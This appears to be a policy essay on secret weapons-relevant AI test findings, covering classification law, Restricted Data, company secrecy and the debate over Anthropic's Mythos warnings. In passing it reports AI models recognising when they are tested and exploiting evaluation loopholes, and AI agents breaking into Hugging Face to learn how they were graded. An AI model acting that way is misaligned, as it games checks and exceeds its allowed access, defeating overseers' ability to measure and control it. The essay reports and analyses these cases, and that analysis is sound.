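# Secret weapons-relevant findings in AI research and the public evidence on AI safety

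## What the findings are, who holds them and how they are kept from the public

Weapons-relevant findings in AI research are results, methods and test scores that show how an AI model could help someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. AI companies, government laboratories and outside specialists produce them when they test models. Some findings are public, but others stay with the people who produced them, even though companies and officials cite them or act on them when they decide whether to release a model or write rules. Findings that are used this way but that outsiders cannot inspect are called hidden evidence.

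### The tests behind the findings

Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model could turn out to be able to advise on nerve agents even though its developer never intended that. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so someone has to test it.

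A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. The simplest kind is an exam. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, cites one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

An exam score measures what a model knows rather than what a person could do with it, so researchers also measure uplift. This is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one group use the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues report that early uplift studies found small effects or none, but that a more recent one, on models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help.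 Participants work on harmless stand-ins for weapons work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because running or publishing the real experiment could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The evidence is therefore indirect even when all of it is published.

### Five things that can stay hidden

"They are keeping the results secret" can mean different things, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose magicians guard the method behind a famous card trick, and a developer wants to know whether its new model would reveal how it is done. The developer recruits 40 amateurs and gives 20 of them the model for a weekend and the other 20 a search engine. By the end, 14 of the 20 with the model (70%) can perform the trick, compared with 5 of the 20 without it (25%), an uplift of 45 percentage points.

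The **method** consists of the successful amateurs' questions, the model's answers and the technique that resulted. Anyone who reads the method can carry out the technique, which makes it the clearest case of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

The **test result** is the pair of numbers, 14 and 5. Nobody learns the trick from them, but they are slightly hazardous because someone who wants to cheat can tell from them which tool to buy.

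The developer also decided before the weekend that it would be concerned if more than ten of the twenty succeeded. An outsider who knows the score but not this **threshold for concern** cannot tell whether the company considers 14 alarming, or whether it changed the threshold after seeing the score.

The **criteria for a decision** come next. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer might block questions about card tricks or sell the model only to members of the magicians' guild, in which case somebody must decide who counts as a member. The criteria also include the burden of proof. One company may restrict a model only if the test shows that it helps, while another may restrict it unless the test shows that it does not. Outsiders can infer from the first company's restriction that the model did well, but from the second's they may learn only that the test was inconclusive. OpenAI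 and Anthropic followed the second, more cautious rule in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards against weapons misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI called the step precautionary and cited a lack of "definitive evidence", while Anthropic had not found that its model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out.

Last, the developer can withhold the **fact that a test took place**. If it never mentions the weekend test, outsiders don't know to ask about the rest. They can't tell from its silence whether it ran an alarming test, a reassuring one or none.

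In June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The public therefore knows that the testing programme exists and who makes the decision, but not what the tests or the threshold are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, and objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about the testing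 framework that a nonprofit sought through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### Government classification

Several separate mechanisms keep findings from the public, and they differ in who can impose them and in how long they last. The most formal is classification, by which a government restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. In the United States the general rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, as ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.)

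An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and for Top Secret, the highest level, this must be "exceptionally grave damage". Finally, the US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.

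Because of the ownership condition, officials ordinarily cannot use this order to classify the results when an AI company tests its own model for its own purposes, however dangerous those results are. If the company does the same work under a government contract, an official can classify the results.

Officials may classify a compilation of public facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not. A leak does not declassify information. An agency that receives a request for records may refuse to confirm or deny that they exist if their existence is itself classified, which is how the state hides the fifth layer of the card-trick example. Members of the public can ask for a review and then appeal. According to ISOO, the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of which had reached it because an agency missed its deadline.

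### Restricted Data, or secrets "at birth"

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept in the Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified.

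Ordinary secrets become secret when an official makes them so, but Restricted Data is "born secret", which means it has that status from the moment it exists, whether a weapons laboratory or an undergraduate produces it. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, argues that this also applies to what an AI model produces. If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, its answer may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model put it together entirely from public sources. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could themselves be born secret, because nobody can reliably filter what a downloaded copy produces.

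This is a legal argument, and the nearest precedent gives it only partial support. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer Howard Morland had assembled from open material and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge granted a preliminary injunction. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, the courts later dismissed the case as moot without a definitive ruling, so the case did not settle how far the doctrine binds private people.

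In practice, the department's procedure is narrower than the slogan "secret at birth" suggests. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information generated privately, outside a government contract, is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the determination, but the notice need not reveal any details, so the public may learn only that a secret exists (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*). It is not obvious how information can be secret "at birth" if the decision comes afterwards. Under the statute's logic, the Secretary only recognises that the information was already Restricted Data, but a developer wondering about its own model has no official answer until the Secretary signs.

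Officials seem to have used this power rarely. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, collected three cases with the help of a serving and a former head of the department's classification office. The cases were SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium; a similar laser technology; and some laser-fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. The KMS case rests on one official's recollection. All three concerned physical technologies that a private party had developed.

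The same regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm, or comment on the accuracy of, anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data. If a researcher publishes a claim that a model has worked out a sensitive piece of bomb design, the experts best placed to judge it are not allowed to say whether it is right, so their silence is not evidence for or against the claim.

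Biology, chemistry and computer security have no equivalent of the born-secret rule, though other laws apply in some cases. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate technical data covered by American export controls on arms and dual-use technology, which would limit what a company may share with foreigners. But when a company finds a biological, chemical or computer security hazard in its own model, it mostly decides for itself what to publish.

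### Company secrecy, contracts and managed access

AI developers can keep findings from the public even when the findings are not classified. Much of what they know about their models is proprietary, and they may withhold it as a trade secret. When they do publish, they may first redact, or remove, some passages. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with the reasons for its redactions: proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analyses still in progress. Only the second reason concerns danger, and a redaction looks the same on the page whichever reason applies.

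Non-disclosure agreements also bind people outside the company, so an evaluator who signs one may know a test result and be unable to speak about it. Governments are bound as well. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, subject to confidentiality and non-disclosure terms. Anyone who wants access to classified information must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

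Under managed access, a developer restricts the model itself to vetted users. R&D World dates the practice for the strongest models to April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began offering Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models that are good at finding software flaws, only to security organisations they had approved. OpenAI also restricted access to its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind over biosecurity concerns. The developer may publish a good deal about such a model, including its test scores, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

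Software flaws are usually kept secret only temporarily. Someone who finds a flaw customarily tells the maker first, and the details come out after the maker has written a patch, because publishing them earlier would help attackers exploit the flaw. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws awaiting patches. R&D World reports that in the first month of Project Glasswing, the restricted programme around Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a federal clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate the patches. Unlike a classified weapons design, a flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, so the reason to keep it secret no longer applies.

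### Who sees what

The developer normally sees the most, including the training data, the internal test scores, and models more capable than any it has released. But it does not always see everything about its own product, as in the nuclear case. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that its staff acted as adversaries and tried to get dangerous information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

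After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from innocent ones. According to Anthropic, officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with company staff. The staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, though in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. The public has those percentages, while the company also has the warning signs. The NNSA knows what the testers actually got out of Claude, but Anthropic perhaps knows only part of it.

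Other government testers see models that the public cannot use. The main American one is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, and that evaluators from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. ExecutiveGov reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Government testers can therefore measure capabilities that a member of the public cannot see when the released model refuses a dangerous question.

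Outside evaluators under contract to a developer may get early access and some internal material, but the contract determines what they see and what they may publish. Vetted users can observe how a restricted model behaves without ever seeing the evaluation that led the company to restrict it. The public gets only what the others choose to release. In biology and chemistry, Bengio and colleagues found that this ranges from detailed results to nothing.

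This arrangement raises the questions of how much these holders keep hidden and what outsiders may reasonably infer from evidence they know exists but cannot see.

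## Should outsiders believe warnings that rest on hidden evidence?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company had decided "not to make it generally available". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the announcement at the start of an article on why AI executives call their own products dangerous. Almost two weeks later, outsiders had learned little more, and SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026) described information about the model as "tightly controlled".

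Some people took the announcement as a warning from those best placed to give one, while others with the same documents took it as a sales pitch. They disagreed about how much people should believe a claim they cannot check, which was already a matter of debate before Mythos.

### The case for listening

Safety advocates, meaning here people who want governments and companies to act on AI warnings before there is public proof, start from the fact that developers know things outsiders do not. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024, made this point publicly. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

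The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how serious the various risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees could have disclosed it, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower law gave them little protection, because it mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

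They asked companies to promise not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. Companies would also tolerate open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets, and would not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after the other channels had failed.

The letter contains no findings and doesn't mention weapons. The dangers it lists are inequality, manipulation, misinformation and loss of control over AI systems. Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, criticised the signatories for concentrating on legal protections when they could have addressed the problems themselves. That seems a little harsh, since their complaint was that their contracts kept them quiet, but it does identify the letter's limits as evidence. The letter shows that insiders thought the gap between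 private and public knowledge was large and important, but not what the private knowledge was.

The gap has not closed since. Bengio and colleagues list developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary among the institutional obstacles to managing AI risk. When companies do share information, they may share it only with selected recipients. Scorah and Petras (2026) complain in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that workers and watchdogs were excluded. Governments can be just as secretive. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued for the US testing framework, received 132 pages in September 2026, but nearly everything of interest was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

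The advocates next argue that the evidence outsiders are missing would mostly show greater danger. A developer that finds its model gives mediocre advice on explosives can publish the result without much worry. But if it finds that the model can guide an amateur through a step that used to stop amateurs, it has good reason to keep quiet. The advocates conclude that secrecy removes the most dangerous results first, so the true danger is at least as great as the public record suggests, and probably greater.

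Even developers' own records may understate their models' dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer's tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy. Advocates of believing the warnings argue that for weapons, waiting is the worse mistake, because an unnecessary restriction can be lifted later, while public proof that a model helps people build a biological weapon might be an attack.

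### When the hidden results are the reassuring ones

The lower-bound argument holds only if holders withhold mostly alarming results and the results they publish are not exaggerated.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests, of which four give alarming results and six give reassuring ones. If it withholds three of the alarming results, the public sees one alarming result out of seven (14%). The true share is 40%, so the published share is a lower bound. If the developer instead publishes all four alarming results and only two of the reassuring ones, the public sees four out of six (67%), and the record overstates the danger. Outsiders see only the published results, so they can't easily tell which has happened.

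A developer might exaggerate a danger because alarm attracts attention. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's training, failures and safety problems. They resemble compulsory disclosures, like the list of side effects on a medicine, but companies publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it along. The article suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy". *Against Credulous AI Hype* shares this suspicion but draws a more careful conclusion. It argues that readers should treat the documents that accompany a model release as advertising to customers and investors, without assuming that everything in them is false.

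Anthropic gave the Mythos model 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts at each group. It succeeded fully in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer reported the next figure in the model's system card, which shows that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. With those two removed, the rate fell to 4.4%.

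Anthropic published both percentages. If it had published only the first, the public record would have exaggerated how broad the model's skill was, and the withheld result would have been the reassuring one. A company that cared only about looking dangerous would have left out the 4.4%, so its inclusion is some evidence against the view that system cards are pure advertising. Ottenheimer complains that the company's publicity, and then the press, emphasized the larger number.

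Advocates can keep a narrower version of the lower bound. One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something, however many failures are withheld. Mythos, for example, turned two Firefox bugs into working attacks. The withheld failures would matter for estimating how often it succeeds, against which targets and with how much help. A government needs to know these things when it decides whether to restrict a model, so the lower bound is weakest for the decision people most want to base on it.

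Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. That error makes models look more dangerous than they are, but models also tend to recognize when they are being tested, which can make them look less dangerous. Even someone with access to all the hidden evidence would have to judge which error was larger. The answer probably differs between hacking, where a computer can confirm that an attack worked, and biology, where it can't.

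Hidden evidence can also be wrong. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, whom Marcus quotes, argues that secrecy leads to corruption and to "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". Critics can challenge a published error, as they did with the 72.4% figure within a week. If the figure had appeared only in a classified briefing, perhaps nobody in the room would have asked what the result was without the two easiest bugs.

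### The case for doubt

Most of the sceptics accept that AI does harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI and has a background in nuclear safety. The institute said in November 2026 that she uses the established field of risk assessment to distinguish real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

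Her objection to the Mythos announcement was therefore about method. In AI Now Institute's *Safety First Puts Anthropic Ahead in Game of AI Spin*, she noted that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws). She said Anthropic could present its refusal to release the model as a public service "when it simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their ...". Ajder, another commentator in the article, disagreed: "I don't see this as security theatre."

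Khlaaf had made the general argument a year earlier in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025). Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the methods and vocabulary of traditional safety engineering with vaguer ones. In fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will bear, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that threshold. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now also decide how much risk is acceptable. Their main worry is military adoption, where the AI Now Institute quotes Khlaaf on "vague claims of capabilities" that fail to meet basic safety thresholds. A vague claim that a model is powerful can therefore both frighten legislators and interest defence ministries.

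Ottenheimer examined the Mythos papers in more detail. Seven of the system card's 244 pages covered computer security, and they contained no list of flaws by their public catalogue numbers, no breakdown by severity, no baseline for comparison and no independent reproduction. Newspapers repeated the claim that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. That claim appeared in Anthropic's publicity but not in the card. By his account, the publicity cited a blog post that cited the card, which did not give the number.

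The Firefox test had other limits. An earlier Anthropic model, not Mythos, had found the crashes, and Mozilla had already fixed the bugs in the next version. Mythos attacked a part of the browser running on its own, without the "sandbox" that normally contains an intruder.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. For Mythos, the headline claim was about discovering unknown flaws in fully defended software, but the Firefox test involved exploiting known flaws in partly undefended software. Even if the test was accurate, it could leave the headline claim unsupported.

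Some sceptics want a blunter rule. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport advises readers to discount almost entirely what AI companies claim about their own models. This rule saves time, but it also discards the 4.4%.

### What the warners stand to gain

Sceptics give motive as the main reason for the discount. The people who issue warnings may gain money, attention or favourable rules from them.

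The financial motive is the easiest to see. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*), so investors' beliefs about how powerful its models are now directly affect what those shares can sell for. Khlaaf had earlier said that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*). The linguist Emily Bender sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and argues that talk of danger to humanity also draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, 2026, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*).

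The critics disagree about what AI companies want from regulation. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies write and that burden smaller or foreign rivals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks that calling AI dangerous helps to keep regulators away. Both could be right, because weak rules written by the companies may prevent stronger ones. But if both more and less regulation would confirm the critics' theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. Anthropic's warnings did not protect it from the export controls that led it to shut off its Fable 5 model in June 2026, as Masnick and Gellis's site Techdirt reported.

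Companies also have motives to play down danger. The *Right to Warn* signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and an alarming test result invites oversight and can delay a release. Keeping Mythos from the general public meant forgoing sales, at least for a while, although Ottenheimer suspects that exclusivity was part of the product. So someone who knows only that the speaker has an interest does not know whether to adjust the claim up or down.

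Outsiders can consider where a claim was made and what consequences the company would face if it were false. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an amended version of Anthropic's share filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. This example concerns the speed of AI research, not weapons, but it shows why the setting matters. A company can face lawsuits over a misleading share filing, which is not usually true of a blog post. However, "may" commits the company to very little, lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, and some investors would see the warning as good news.

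A government acting on a warning is better evidence than a company issuing one, because the government isn't selling the model. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials were apparently worried that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking abilities. But they also seem to have worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers, so the request is only partly evidence of what officials had seen.

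### Dangerous compared with what?

The sceptics' most useful argument is that the right measure is the added risk over existing tools, which applies the idea of uplift to the whole world outside the laboratory. This argument holds even if every warning is sincere.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare hacking with language models to hacking with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Security researchers have long used fuzzers, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone can download them. Fuzzers ended up improving security because defenders used them too and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. If society absorbed the step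 from unaided humans to fuzzers, they argue, it is worth asking whether the further step to language models calls for extraordinary measures.

For biology, sceptics argue that an attacker needs more than information. The attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill that written instructions do not convey. A model that removes one barrier may add little risk if the others remain.

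Narayanan and Kapoor's older essay *AI safety is not a model property*, listed in *At a glance*, compares making a model that cannot be misused with making a computer that cannot be used for bad things. If they are right, even publishing a hidden test score could not settle how dangerous a model is, because that also depends on the defences around the model.

The security researchers who disputed Mythos tested the comparison directly. AISLE, a security start-up, gave the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small models that anyone can download. Ottenheimer reports that all eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill for AI), compared with $25 for Mythos's input. In flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*, Ottenheimer later described running cheap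 audits of his own. He also reports that the network company Cisco ran six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code and concluded that its results did not depend on any one of them. Cisco credited the "harness", the software that feeds code to the model and checks its output.

This is decent evidence that Mythos was less exceptional than the headlines implied, but AISLE already knew which flaws it was looking for. Recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Cisco disclosed no methodology for its result, as Ottenheimer himself points out, so this evidence is hidden too, and sceptics should discount it by the same rule they apply to Anthropic.

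The Firefox test also looks different when judged by added risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and weaker model, had picked out the same two promising bugs as Mythos but could not turn them into attacks. Ottenheimer dismisses that last step as mechanical work for which specialists have had tools for a decade. That may be true for specialists, but an attacker without their skills could know about a weakness and still be unable to use it to break in.

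Devin reports in *Anthropic's Most Capable Model Yet Still Cannot Verify Its Own Output* that the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. That makes it hard to argue that the announcement was all marketing. But the result doesn't fully answer Khlaaf or Kapoor and Narayanan, because it compares Mythos with older models, and they want it compared with a competent person using a fuzzer.

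The same institute found that Mythos stalled on a simulated industrial control system, but this result may be less reassuring than it looks. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* repeats a caution from David Lie and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote about the model in *The Mythos Question* (2026). They warn that Mythos may succeed at such tasks when used by someone with specialist knowledge that AI companies lack. If so, a failure in the laboratory would reflect the testers' lack of expertise more than the model's limits, and the advocates could again argue that the test results are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

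Masnick wrote on Techdirt in June that the truth was somewhere between hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that Mythos was good and useful but "not magical".

### If the only full proof is a recipe

In some fields, complete proof of a danger would be a set of instructions for causing it, so it cannot be safely published. Sceptics who refuse to act until they see that proof will not act before an attack. They would doubt the warning whether or not the danger was real, so their doubt is not evidence either way.

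Khlaaf's criticism of the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with government help is hard for outsiders to check. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to catch. That is a reasonable argument, although a model might also assemble something sensitive from public facts. Publishing what the government's testers got out of Claude would settle the question, but the law forbids that if they got anything serious, so the public record would look the same whether she is right or wrong.

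Sceptics can reply that they seldom ask for the dangerous method itself. In the card-trick example, publishing the method was dangerous, but publishing the scores was only slightly so. Khlaaf asked for a baseline and a false-positive rate, and Ottenheimer asked for severity ratings and an independent reproduction. None of these would teach anyone to attack a browser. With software, a company can even withhold the method in April and disclose it after users have installed the patch. Ottenheimer accepted that timetable in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), which advised readers to defer any decision that rested on the Mythos claim until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised report was due.

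This reply works well for computer security, less well for biology, and hardly at all for nuclear weapons, where there is never a patch. Advocates can add that outsiders must also take the company's false-positive rate on trust unless someone independent measured it.

They can also object to the delay. A business deciding whether to buy Mythos loses little by waiting three months, but a government may have less time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. In November 2026 Mowshowitz noted that a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had been able to compromise Firefox. If the lead is that short, a government that waits for a full public report may lose much of its time to prepare.

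Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different lesson from the same estimate. They want a higher standard of justification for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, that fall on companies instead of attackers, or that bypass normal lawmaking. They argue that secret restrictions would gain only a few months, and that governments should use that time to build resilience by measures such as patching software in hospitals and power grids, paying people to report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not the hidden evidence is as bad as its holders suggest, so people can support them without believing a warning. Advocates could accept most of this and still object that defenders need to know what to defend first, and that this information may be in the hidden files. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government has a poor record on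 resilience work.

The two have since partly changed their view in response to events. In 2026, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly AI abilities could improve in fields such as computer security. They are still unsure whether attackers will gain more than defenders, but they now think the evidence justifies urgent action.

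They changed their minds in September because of public events, five months after Anthropic warned about a model that almost nobody could see. Someone who favours believing such warnings would count those five months as lost. A sceptic can answer that public evidence arrived in time because, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress, the agents did little serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. With a biological weapon, public evidence might come too late, since the first visible incident could be far worse than a break-in at a software company.

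### The facts that would settle more of it

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much liberty to give up for protection against an uncertain danger. But a good deal of it is about facts, including how much governments and companies withhold. If companies publish most of their alarming scores and withhold only the methods, the public record is nearly complete and the lower-bound argument adds little. If whole categories of results go unpublished, outsiders have to consider what those results might show, including that some may be reassuring.

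An official who hints at worse things in classified files deserves more attention if secret state programmes regularly learn things years before the public does, and less if those programmes are testing the same commercial models as everyone else.

Outsiders can also consider the record of earlier warnings. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The latest followed the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A yearly alarm may mean that the people raising it are unreliable, or that they keep seeing the same problem get worse. Counting the alarms cannot distinguish between these explanations, but checking how specific past claims turned out might.

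Finally, the two sides disagree about whether anyone can check a dangerous finding without publishing it. If a trusted tester can confirm a result and publish only that confirmation, the sceptics can have their evidence while the advocates keep the dangerous details secret. Otherwise, outsiders will have to keep judging the people who make the claims.

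## Should dangerous findings be kept secret?

Until the summer of 2026, the US government published results from some of its tests of AI models. CAISI, for example, reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

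The people who hold the results have to decide whether to publish them. "The results" can mean any of the five things in the card-trick example: the method, the test result, the threshold for concern, the criteria for a decision, and the fact that a test took place. A good reason to hide one of these may not apply to another.

### How true information does harm

Much of the vocabulary used to argue for secrecy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He begins with the "data hazard", such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In the dispute over AI testing, the equivalent is the method, which hardly anyone wants to publish.

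Bostrom's category of "idea hazards" extends the case for secrecy beyond methods. A general idea can be enough to cause harm, because a capable person can work out the details. Sometimes people need only learn that something is possible, as with the atomic bomb. By this reasoning, publishing even a bare score can do harm. If a government reports that amateurs with a chatbot completed a difficult step in making a toxin, people who had given up on that step may try again.

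An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must find the few that work well, so a list of what most worries experts shortens the search. Bostrom's example is a country that focuses its public discussion on defence against viruses, which may signal to an enemy that viral weapons are promising. A threshold that named a particular pathogen would have the same effect, and announcing that someone had tested for it might too.

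How much secrecy these arguments justify depends on what people already know. In 1944 the feasibility of an atomic bomb was secret. By late 2026 anyone who follows the news knows that AI models can find and exploit software flaws, so one more score on a hacking test reveals little. The public results in biology are less conclusive, so a clear demonstration could still reveal something new.

Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Hiding a test's existence therefore works only if nobody notices the attempt. The United States can no longer hide the existence of its cyber testing programme, because the order that created it is public, but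 it could still conceal individual tests.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers. When partial information causes the problem, he thinks the remedy may be to release the rest. He does not conclude that governments should hide more, and he notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power".

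### The reasons for closing the American results

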